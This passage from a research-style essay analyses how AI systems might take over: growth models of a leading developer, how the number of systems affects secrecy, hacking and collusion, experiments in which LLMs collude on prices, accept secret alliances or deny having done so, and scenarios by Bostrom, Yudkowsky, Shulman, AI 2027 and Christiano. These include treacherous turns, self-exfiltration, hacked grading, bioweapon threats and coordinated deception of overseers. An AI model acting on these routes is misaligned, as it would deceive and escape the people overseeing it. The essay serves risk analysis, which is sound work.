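Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with random values for the strength of each effect and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months for the leader. In about a fifth of the runs, the dynamics favoured the follower catching up. In about half, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was still only about 30 percent richer on average.

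The length of the head start had almost no effect on how often the follower could catch up, but it did affect how extreme the outcome was. When investment responded quickly to new technology, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges of values the model draws from, so they are not forecasts. About 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps arose in runs where a technological lead directly added to its own growth, as it might if only the leader had automated AI research. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, which made it positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Roughly three-quarters of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. The model mostly shows how much the outcome depends on whether AI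 research speeds up further AI research, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

How much the follower can do also depends on whether technology is self-reinforcing. Sytsma repeated the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, but had the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and research prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but only 12 percent of runs with it. Acting earlier helped in both cases.

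The model leaves out loss of control and assumes that AI systems work reliably for their owners. It also measures only wealth, but a country a hundred times poorer than its rival could still have nuclear weapons. The main lesson about power-seeking AI is indirect. A system that gained control of the leading bloc's AI early might not need to take dramatic action, because the bloc's growing wealth would increase the system's power anyway.

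### What narrows a lead and what widens it

A rival that steals the leader's model weights can erase the lead immediately if it has enough chips to run the model. But the leader keeps improving its models, so the rival will fall behind again unless it can continue the research. If capability doubles every month, the stolen model will be an eighth as capable as the leader's newest one after three months.

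Open models, whose weights anyone can download, help the whole field in a similar way. They help less the further they lag behind the frontier and the faster capability grows.

Sabotage narrows the lead by slowing the leader. If sabotage delays a developer with a three-month lead by two months, its advantage at a four-month doubling time falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use this threat against each other. If one state seems about to gain a strategic monopoly, its rivals have reason to stop it, because they would be in danger whether it kept control of its AI or lost it. They could hack its training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

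The standoff works only if rivals can see what is happening and act in time. Suppose a state needs three months to notice a dangerous project, agree on a response and carry it out. In that time, the project's systems will become 1.7 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. An intelligence explosion driven by software would be especially hard to notice, because it might happen inside existing data centres.

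States have also hesitated to sabotage their rivals before. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not go through with it, and China got the bomb. An attack on a data centre could start a war, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about what would provoke one, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. Sabotage by rival states would also do little to stop an AI system that was quietly gaining power inside a project nobody considered threatening.

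Feedback in research is probably the strongest force pushing toward a single leading system. A developer whose AI does better research gets its next model sooner, and if it keeps that model for its own use, its rivals get none of the benefit.

Scarce compute also helps whoever has the most of it. With equally good software, a developer with three times as many chips can run three times as many copies of its AI system. Rivals can copy an idea much faster than they can build a chip plant. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips and guard model weights, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. These measures would also make it harder for honest competitors to catch up.

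Secrecy helps the leader too, and developers already practise it, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's assessment. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether one company is getting further ahead of the others.

### How close were the leading developers in 2026?

AISI's hacking tests give a rough idea of the gap between leading developers. In results reported in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had achieved in April on the test called The Last Ones, but Mythos was scoring higher by then. If OpenAI was one month behind, and hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months, Anthropic's model was only about 16 percent more capable at hacking. By December, OpenAI's models had solved AISI's hardest range, so the lead in hacking seems to have switched at least once in eight months.

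The real gap could be larger or smaller, because ten attempts per model are too few to distinguish models of similar ability, and the date of a test depends partly on when a developer gives AISI access. Developers also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so each company must guess how far ahead or behind it is. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the same uncertainty about relative strength would discourage AI systems from attacking each other.

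Differences in how fast developers improve may matter more than the gap between them on any one date. If two developers start level, and one doubles its capability every four months while the other takes six, the first will be twice as capable as the second after a year and four times as capable after two. METR's estimates suggest that Anthropic has sped up more than the field as a whole, though part of the difference may be an artefact.

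## How does the number of systems change which routes can succeed?

Carlsmith says his eleven mechanisms matter in "roughly similar ways" whether one AI system dominates the world or many have comparable power, though he adds that competition and cooperation are more complex when there are many. Money, computers and secrecy would be useful to a power-seeking system in either case, but its odds of getting them differ a good deal, because a system with equals has to compete with those equals as well as with people.

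A rival can obstruct a system or help it, depending mostly on where their interests conflict. Two systems that want the same data centre will obstruct each other. But if both would benefit from weaker laws on monitoring AI, each helps the other by pushing for them, even if they have never communicated.

### Six routes compared

Secrecy is probably harder for a system with equals. A dominant system has to hide only from people and their weaker tools, whereas one of many also has to hide from rivals about as capable as itself. A rival that finds evidence of a plot could report it or use it for blackmail. But a system can go unnoticed more easily when many are misbehaving at once. Investigators who can examine ten suspicious incidents a month will miss 99 percent of them if a thousand occur.

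Hacking often depends on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Suppose each comparable rival system has a 5 percent chance per month of finding a particular flaw and getting it fixed. The flaw would have a 54 percent chance of lasting a year with one rival, but only 0.2 percent with ten. This assumes that the rivals want the flaw fixed for everyone. A power-seeking rival might instead protect its own computers and save the flaw for later, which would leave people as exposed as before. Intruders can also make each other's work easier, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind.

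A system with a unique skill can charge a lot for it. If twenty systems can do the same work, each can charge little more than its running costs, unless they all keep their prices high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives a rough idea of the difference. In its simulated market, each of four sellers earns about 0.08 per period when they compete and 0.20 when they all charge the monopoly price. Competition would therefore make it harder for any one system to get rich, and customers would keep more of the gains.

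How the number of systems affects social influence depends largely on whether they have the same goal. If two equally persuasive systems support opposing candidates, their efforts may largely cancel out, and each has a reason to expose the other's lies. If twenty systems all support a law that lets AI systems own property, their efforts don't offset each other. Competing propaganda might also lead people to distrust whatever they read, which would make further propaganda less effective but also make people less likely to believe a true warning about AI.

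Automated infrastructure is harder to seize all at once if different systems run it. If one system runs most of a country's power stations, that system can shut them all down, and so can anyone who breaks into it. If ten systems with different software each run a tenth of the stations, an attacker has to break into each one or get its cooperation. But people depend on AI for electricity in both cases, and ten systems that cooperate have as much leverage as one.

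Finally, an open attack on people is riskier for a system that has equally powerful rivals. The attack would use up machines it might need against those rivals and show them what the system can do. But the systems might build more weapons to guard against one another, and those weapons could kill a great many people even if no system was targeting them.

The number of systems seems to matter most for secrecy, hacking and force, where rival systems can stop a system that people could not. It matters less for money and social influence, in that AI systems as a group could gain at people's expense even if no single system wins.

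### When one attempt encourages others

Rivals can also help a system by accident, for example when one system's attack creates the disorder that another was waiting for. Even a theft from banks would occupy investigators who might otherwise have caught a second system.

Suppose ten systems are waiting for a good opportunity to gain power. One will try now, a second will try after one attempt has weakened the opposition, a third after two, and so on. The first attempt will then set off the other nine in turn. But if the other nine would all wait for at least two attempts, none of them will follow the first. The outcome therefore depends on how much damage the early attempts do and how quickly people repair it. With more systems, it is also more likely that one is impatient enough to start.

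### Keeping a plot hidden

Systems that plot together have to trust each other not to tell. If each of n systems has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, it stays hidden with probability 0.95^n. The table gives this probability for several group sizes and for two other chances of exposure:

| Independent systems | 1% chance each | 5% chance each | 20% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
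| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Almost zero |

Adding systems does not make exposure more likely if they are all copies that decide alike. If there is a 5 percent chance that the copies expose the plot, there is a 95 percent chance that it stays hidden, whether there are 20 copies or 20,000. If a hundred systems consist of twenty copies each of five models, and the models decide independently but copies of the same model always decide alike, the chance that the plot stays hidden is 0.95^5, or 77 percent. The chance of exposure therefore depends much more on the number of independent decisions than on the number of running copies.

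Real copies would fall in between, because they see different things and have different instructions. But the Hugging Face attack suggests that their decisions can be far from independent. Roughly 700 agents joined it, and investigators found no case in which one alerted a human. If each agent had had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that none would was less than one in a trillion. Either the true chance per agent was much lower or the agents tended to decide alike, and both would make large groups of copies better at keeping secrets than the simple formula implies.

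The calculation covers only systems that know about the plot. A careful plotter would tell as few others as possible, so even if there are a hundred systems in the world, only a few might be able to expose it. People also have to believe the system that reports the plot. Rival systems may have reasons to accuse each other falsely, and if investigators receive dozens of false reports a month, they may ignore the true one.

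### Can copies rely on each other?

Copies of one model that share a goal have nothing to bargain over. Even copies with rival goals may cooperate more easily than other rivals, because each can expect the others to reason as it does.

A game adapted for AI models in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) shows why this might matter. Two players each receive 10 points per round and decide how many to put in a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. A player gets back only 0.8 for each point it contributes, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But if both players are certain to make the same choice, the other player matches every point, and each gets back 1.6. Both then do best to contribute everything, which earns each of them 16 points a round instead of 10.

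Long and Teplica told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. In the first study, the claim that they were playing themselves was false, and it changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. Models instructed to prioritise the common good usually contributed less when told they were playing themselves, while models instructed to prioritise their own score usually contributed more. The effect shrank, and in some cases reversed, when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing.

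The third study used four real copies of each model. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when it was told this and instructed to prioritise the common good. Llama 4 contributed less when it was told this and instructed to act selfishly. Only seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. These models evidently did not follow the argument that copies should cooperate because they choose alike. Newer models might follow it, but the experiment gives little reason to assume they would.

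### Deals between systems with different goals

Systems with different goals could still divide the gains from working together. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model of attack and defence, the systems cannot settle their conflict by bargaining, but both sides would often prefer a settlement. Suppose two evenly matched systems are competing for resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than 40. The resources they divide could include things that people now own.

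Systems that plot together would have difficulty making their deal binding. Suppose two systems agree to overthrow people and split the gains, worth 100, equally. Once people can no longer intervene, nothing stops the stronger system from turning on the weaker one. If the stronger would win everything 70 percent of the time, the weaker should expect about 30 from the plan, not the 50 it was promised. If people offer it a guaranteed 40 to expose the plot, it does better by siding with them.

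People would have to make their own promise credible too. A system that expects its developer to accept the information and then retrain it has little reason to come forward. Developers could build a reputation for keeping such promises, but this takes time, and an AI system may be unable to check it. The systems might try to verify each other's promises by inspecting each other's code, but people can't yet reliably read a model's goals from the numbers that make it up, and AI systems might not be able to either.

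Promises are easier to keep when the parties will meet again. In Lee's market, a seller that undercuts three rivals charging the monopoly price can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 in that period. If the rivals respond by competing from then on, it earns 0.08 per period instead of 0.20. It gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in each later period, so undercutting does not pay if the market lasts at least two more periods.

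A takeover is more like the last round of such a game, because betrayed partners may never get a chance to retaliate. In Long and Teplica's second study, Llama 4 always cut its contributions in the last of the 20 rounds. Qwen3 also did this in the first study, but not in the second. Still, these results suggest that a long record of cooperation between two AI systems would be weak evidence that they would share power after a takeover.

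### Experiments on collusion

Lee tested whether AI models can keep prices high without communicating, and whether it matters that they are copies. He put cheap models from four companies in charge of the four sellers and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The models saw past prices but could not exchange messages. Lee tried 11 combinations of models and ran each one 20 times for 200 periods. He scored them on an index in which 0 means the profits of ordinary competition and 1 means the profits of a monopoly. These are some of the averages:

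| Sellers | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Four copies of Claude | 0.79 |
| Four copies of Gemini | 0.72 |
| Four copies of DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| Four copies of GPT | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| Two Claude and two GPT | −0.04 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

The choice of model mattered a lot. Collusion averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across markets of copies of a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixing Gemini with Claude produced more collusion than copies of either model alone. Only the market with one of each model seemed clearly less collusive, and even this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

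In a market where two firms chose how much to sell, Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Forbidding collusion in the models' instructions did not reduce it, but an external enforcement system did.

However, high prices in Lee's experiment do not necessarily mean that the models coordinated well. In four of the 20 runs with copies of Gemini, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. That price was far above the monopoly price of about 2.05 and brought each seller less than half the profit of ordinary competition, yet the models described it as stable cooperation. The copies of GPT also tended to charge too much, which is why their index is negative. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude rarely responded when a rival undercut them, so they may have kept prices high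 mainly because they stopped changing them, not because they had found a way to punish undercutting.

A plot against people would need secrecy and trust as well as similar behaviour. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would accept a secret advantage in four-player games. They offered each model a private communication channel or private strategic hints to share with a partner of its choice. They told the model that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and that the model was free to refuse. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of the time.

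The partner also had to agree to the alliance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused, so only 3 to 30 percent of the alliances they proposed took effect, depending on the model and the tool. This shows how a varied group can be harder to organise than a group of willing copies.

The refusals depended on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every offer of the channel and about half the offers of hints. The other model that had refused, Qwen2.5-72B, also accepted many neutral offers. A system recruiting partners for a plot would have no reason to describe it as unfair. Even a system that refused to join might not report the plot. Some newer models denied having accepted an offer when only their public report was visible.

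Wording could also discourage collusion. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16 percent of the time. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent when the researchers stopped telling it to maximise its score, though it still always accepted the channel. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some collusion by changing how they instruct their models, but collusion would be harder to prevent in a model with unintended goals.

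Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play with the tools. In a bluffing game, partners with a private channel showed each other their cards and promised not to challenge each other's bluffs. Their overall rate of challenges fell from 98 to 31 percent, and their scores roughly tripled, which suggests they mostly kept these promises. This is some evidence that AI systems can cooperate without binding agreements. But the models played the game many times and gave up little by keeping their promises, while a partner in a takeover would have much more to gain from breaking one.

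It is unclear whether more capable models would collude more. *Colosseum* (2026) audited agents that were supposed to cooperate with their whole group. It found that when two agents had a secret channel and nobody told them to collude, larger models tended to collude less than smaller ones. The comparison used only ten runs per model, and the researchers call it exploratory. A more capable model might also be better at recognising a test.

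Together, these experiments make it doubtful that differences between models would reliably prevent collusion. But they suggest that a particular model can disrupt it by refusing to take part or by behaving erratically, as GPT did in Lee's markets. None of them tested whether models would help each other gain lasting power over people.

### Are many systems safer for people?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. In their example, each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a single system ended up in control, people would have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, whereas in a large population of systems, about a tenth would be on people's side.

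These allies might be enough to protect people even though most systems are not aligned. People could also gain influence by joining coalitions with systems that do not share their values, as small countries do with larger ones, though a dominant system would not need people as partners.

The argument depends on the systems' values being independent. If each of 20 independent systems has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is. But if all 20 come from similar training methods with the same flaw, they may all be aligned or all be misaligned, in which case the chance that at least one is aligned is still only 10 percent. Carlsmith also expects some correlation between the safety of different developers' systems, because the difficulty of making a system safe affects all of them.

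The effect of adding systems also depends on whether aligned systems can restrain misaligned ones. If a single misaligned system could release a deadly virus before anyone could respond, 19 aligned systems would not help much. In that case, the danger grows with the number of developers. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of releasing such a system, the risk is about 10 percent with five developers and 64 percent with fifty.

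Carlsmith adds that if the less careful developers spend less on safety and more on capability, they might own a growing share of the most powerful systems. He notes that this does not happen in every industry. Drug companies also compete to be first, but regulation, legal liability and market pressure stop them from abandoning safety.

Conflict is another danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between AI systems could kill people as bystanders, even if many of the systems were on their side, and that it might then be safer to gamble once on a single dominant system being aligned. Suppose a world of many systems has a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills everyone, and no other dangers. The total risk reaches about 50 percent after 69 years and about 90 percent after 229 years. A single system with a 10 percent chance of being aligned also carries a 90 percent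 risk. Having many systems therefore looks better if alignment is unlikely or wars are rare, and worse if one system could be made trustworthy with reasonable confidence.

Carlsmith raises a different worry, that competition among AI systems might help people as little as human rivalries have helped chimpanzees. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth, regardless of how many systems there were or how the takeoff had gone.

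The comparison has limits, some of which Carlsmith points out. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence does not always bring control. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and what to let them do. No human faction has ever needed chimpanzees' support, but an AI system might need human support if people still owned the data centres, made the laws and commanded the armies. People would lose much of this bargaining power if AI systems gradually took over the work that others need people to do.

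Competition between AI systems seems more useful for preserving human power than for recovering it. While people still have something to offer, they can reward systems that expose plots and can play rivals off against each other. If people have nothing left that any system needs, the systems could leave them out even while competing intensely with each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for many systems is reasonable if people use the competition early, but the case for it is much weaker if the systems have similar flaws or can agree to divide the world among themselves.

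### Sharing power

Carlsmith considers what might happen if people could not take back the power a misaligned system had gained, or thought that doing so would cause too much damage. The system might have made so many copies of itself that removing them all would require shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Or it might control weapons that would make a war disastrous. People might then compromise with the system, or try to confine it to a limited area, and so keep part of their power.

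He thinks such arrangements are especially easy to imagine in a world of many systems. A dominant system would have little reason to compromise with anyone it could defeat, but one with strong rivals might compromise to avoid making another enemy. Some systems might also help people enforce a deal with other systems.

Carlsmith regards this situation as dire and doubts that it would last. A system with long-term goals that had already gained power against people's wishes would still have reasons to seek more. Suppose it starts with 10 percent of the world's resources and people keep the other 90 percent. If its holdings grow by 30 percent a year and theirs by 5 percent, it will own more than they do in a little over ten years without breaking a promise not to attack. A deal would probably have to limit the system's growth as well as its use of force, and people would need a way to check that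 it was complying.

Carlsmith does not object in principle to sharing power with AI systems. Some future systems might be conscious or have other morally important interests, and they might have a just claim to political rights. Sharing power with them could eventually be the right choice. But he wants people to make that choice deliberately and with a good understanding of what they are doing, rather than have an AI system force it on them.

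## How does a takeover unfold in the scenarios of fast growth?

In most scenarios of fast growth, AI systems first gain control of computers, then deceive or recruit people, and only later rely on robots and weapons. The scenarios differ more in how many systems take part and how much human help those systems need. In the earliest well-known account, a single system quickly surpasses the rest of the world. In the latest, from November 2026, a swarm of agents takes over the company that made it and then grows.

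### A brain in a box

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the earliest account in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In it, a small team builds an AI system, a "brain in a box" in somebody's basement. The system learns to improve itself, and within days or even hours it is far ahead of any other system and more capable than everyone else put together.

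Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the fullest version, in which the takeover has four phases. In the first, the system depends on its programmers for improvements. In the second, it becomes better at AI design than they are, improves itself rapidly and gains other superhuman abilities. In the third, it prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate. If its developers have cut it off from the internet, it hacks its way out or talks someone into connecting it. In the fourth, it is strong enough to stop pretending and attacks. Bostrom calls this switch a treacherous turn. In one of his examples, tiny self-copying factories that the system has spread around the world all release nerve gas or insect-sized robots at the same moment.

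In his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky had already suggested how a system with only an internet connection could get such technology. The system works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Some laboratories advertised delivery within 72 hours, so Yudkowsky imagined the whole process might take about a week.

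This system needs one gullible person rather than a political movement, and it doesn't need robots to exist already. The scenario depends almost entirely on the sudden jump in capability. If the system improved gradually, people could study weaker versions of it, and rival developers would have systems almost as good.

The philosopher Ben Garfinkel doubts that there would be such a jump. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he worries that these scenarios often involve massive leaps by a single system, and that the arguments for them rely on vague concepts and toy thought experiments. Hanson had objected that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread between teams.

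Yudkowsky replied that human evolution suggests a modest improvement in a mind may bring an enormous gain in what it can do. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in design, yet only humans went to the Moon. He also compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission set off, on average, very slightly more than one other. If that number had been just below one, the reaction would have died out. The model of AI research has the same kind of threshold at r = 1.

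Events so far don't fit the first half of the story well. Language models improved over several years in public view, and at least two companies were close to each other in the lead in 2026. AI systems have also become very good at predicting how proteins fold, yet nobody has molecular factories. A superintelligent system might get further, but it would probably still have to wait for experiments. The second half is harder to dismiss. In the feedback model with r = 1.5, the tenth doubling takes about two weeks, so steady growth could still end in what looks like a jump to everyone outside the company.

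Yudkowsky's later scenario depends less on exotic technology, which comes at the end. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the institute's president, tells the story of a system called Sable. A company runs Sable on an enormous number of chips to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable is not all-powerful at the start. It gets copies of itself out of the company, acquires money, and works through people it hires or deceives. Later it starts an epidemic of an engineered disease that causes cancer, and the survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour.

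Soares and Yudkowsky's case does not depend on the details of how a takeover unfolds. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares says that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. He doesn't expect developers to fix the problem when they see early signs of it, because nobody knows how to read the roughly one trillion numbers in a trained model, whereas programmers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line of code.

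### Many systems at once

In June 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with Bostrom, described a takeover by many AI systems. He thinks anyone who considers an event likely should be able to give a few concrete examples of how it might happen, even if a superintelligent system would find a better plan than any person could describe.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman assumes a rapid intelligence explosion in which AI systems do the research. In his scenario, training has left these systems willing to take over if they get the chance, for instance so that they can set their own rewards. Developers may have set some AI systems to police others, but this fails if the systems doing the policing share the goal of those they police, because then all of them can act at once and none will stop the others.

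The AI systems first hack the computers they run on, so that people see nothing wrong, and later use cyber attacks to take control of physical infrastructure. At this stage people could still bomb the data centres or cut off the electricity, so the systems threaten to release biological weapons if anyone attacks them, much as nuclear powers deter one another. They also offer technology and other advantages to countries that cooperate. Meanwhile they build robot armies and hide small "seed" AIs in so many places that people could never be sure of destroying them all.

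The offers could work even if every government would prefer that nobody accepted. Suppose two rival countries would each get an outcome worth 80 if both refused and shut the systems down together, but only 30 if both accepted. If just one accepts, it gets 90 and the other gets 20. Each country then does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 30. A firm agreement made in advance could prevent this, but the rivals would have to trust each other to honor it under threat.

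The biological threat would be less believable while the systems still depend on people. Until they have enough robots, they need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, so carrying out the threat would probably destroy them too. But a government might not want to test the threat if millions of its citizens could die, and the threat only has to work until the robots are ready.

Shulman's account depends most on many systems being willing to join in. Systems from different developers might have different goals, and a single one could ruin the plot by informing on the others. This objection is weaker if the systems tend to make similar decisions, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done. But those agents were mostly copies of one model, and in experiments some models refused to join secret alliances. Shulman's scenario therefore looks most plausible when copies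 of one company's model do nearly all the work, including security.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* (April 2025) with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It tells its story almost month by month and has two endings. Humanity dies out in one of them.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research in stages. Its first research system, Agent-1, makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as people alone could. Agent-3 raises this to four times by March 2027, and Agent-4 to about fifty times by September, when some 300,000 copies of it are thinking at around fifty times human speed. China steals the weights of Agent-2 early in 2027, and by autumn the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about two months behind. The scenario therefore has two leading systems, each with a vast number of copies.

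Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at research more reliably than honesty, and it treats the company's rules as a nuisance to work around. OpenBrain puts it in charge of designing its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence, which someone leaks to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials then has to choose between slowing down and carrying on with a quick fix.

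Their dilemma comes from the speed of research. At fifty times the normal pace, two months produce as much algorithmic progress as people alone would make in more than eight years. OpenBrain could therefore lose a very large advantage through a two-month delay that would hardly matter in an ordinary industry.

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5. The new system gives such good advice that the company and the government come to rely on it. Agent-5 encourages the government to fear China, and the government clears the way for robot factories and new weapons. The economy booms and most people are pleased. The Chinese system, which is also misaligned, does much the same in China. In 2029 the two systems negotiate what people take to be a peace treaty. Under it, they design a new system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce the peace but serves the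 two AIs' goals.

By 2030 the robot economy can run without people. Consensus-1 quietly infects most people with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones.

Hacking plays a smaller part here than in Shulman's account. Governments order the factories and weapons for their own reasons, so the AI systems don't have to seize them. The takeover also takes much longer than the takeoff. About two and a half years pass between Agent-5 and the final attack, mainly because the systems must wait for enough robots. A plan this slow would normally fail during such fast growth, but it works in the story because Agent-5's only serious rival makes a deal with it and because the misaligned systems control the design of their successors.

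For that reason, the story depends most on Agent-4 designing its own successor. From then on, people get their research, security and political advice from systems that all serve the same hidden goal.

In the slowdown ending, the committee intervenes before this happens. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers, and catches the copies lying when it questions them separately. It shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older model, and trains new systems whose written reasoning people can read. The American government gives OpenBrain other companies' computers so that it stays ahead of China despite the delay.

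The Chinese system is still misaligned in this ending. The new American system negotiates with it too, and the Chinese system betrays its owners in return for resources in space. People survive and most become rich, but a small committee is left with enormous power. In both endings, the outcome depends on a bargain between AI systems, and the bargain is safe for people only when one of the systems represents them. The slowdown lasts only months, which is an optimistic estimate of how long researchers would need to learn to build trustworthy systems.

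Critics of *AI 2027* doubt its pace more than the order of its events. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two also disagreed about how well future systems would treat people, and about whether it matters that most current ones seem fairly nice.

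They agreed that the gap between 20 and 50 percent is not very large, and that either figure calls for a serious plan. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the scenario because of its dates. If the same events happened ten years later, people would have more time to learn how to check a successor's goals, but they would still have to do it. The question about nice AIs seems more important because it concerns whether a system like Agent-4 would betray its developers at all.

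### From one company outward

Paul Christiano gave the most recent account in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, on 9–11 November 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He spoke only for himself in the lectures.

He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do today. In the lectures, he adds that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This resembles a decisive strategic advantage, except that many systems could share it. He thinks many people would probably die during the transition or soon afterwards, but he would consider the takeover a disaster even if everyone lived.

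Christiano expects fast growth because companies are automating AI research. He cited a Center for AI Safety test that consists of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems now do about 40 percent of the jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2 percent a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks something similar could happen in machine learning, although it is messier and needs more computing power. If progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster.

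The takeover starts with cheating. Training rewards models for high scores, and when a task is very hard, taking control of the grading may be easier than doing the work. OpenAI's agents did this in July. Christiano asks what would happen if the systems of 2028 failed in the same way.

The AI systems might realise that people would undo the cheating if they discovered it, and begin to treat people as the main obstacle. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano thinks such systems would prefer that everything people rely on be hacked and that fewer people pay attention. To protect their scores, the systems take control of the whole company. They then spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, and each gain makes the next one easier.

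The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarises the later stages, in which the agents copy themselves out of the company, billions of superhuman copies take control of internet-dependent infrastructure, and they overthrow the American government. The number of systems is huge if we count copies, but at first they all come from one developer. No single agent has to be far ahead of the others.

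In the second lecture, Christiano discussed the advantages AI systems would have over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Current systems already have considerable ability in hacking and in politics and persuasion. The other areas may require experience of the physical world, which a system trained inside a data centre might lack. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that such a system could still have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it, because he expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience.

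### Why not just switch it off?

A government would have to know what it was fighting before it could shut anything down. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. When the government took drastic action, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Some people would then resist the shutdown in good faith.

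Shutting systems down early would be easier, but a company might not survive undoing a takeover of its own computers, and any company or country that gives up AI has to compete with others that still use it. Christiano also worries that if a developer pauses because its newest model is dangerous, a foreign government could steal the model, leaving the developer with a close rival and much less freedom to stay paused. He therefore wants companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Better security would also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers.

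Early warning might also fail, because models can behave better when they recognise a test, and OpenAI was slow to trace even the July attack to its own agents.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano has given several estimates, and they are easy to mix up because they have different conditions and cover different periods:

| Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About a coin flip |
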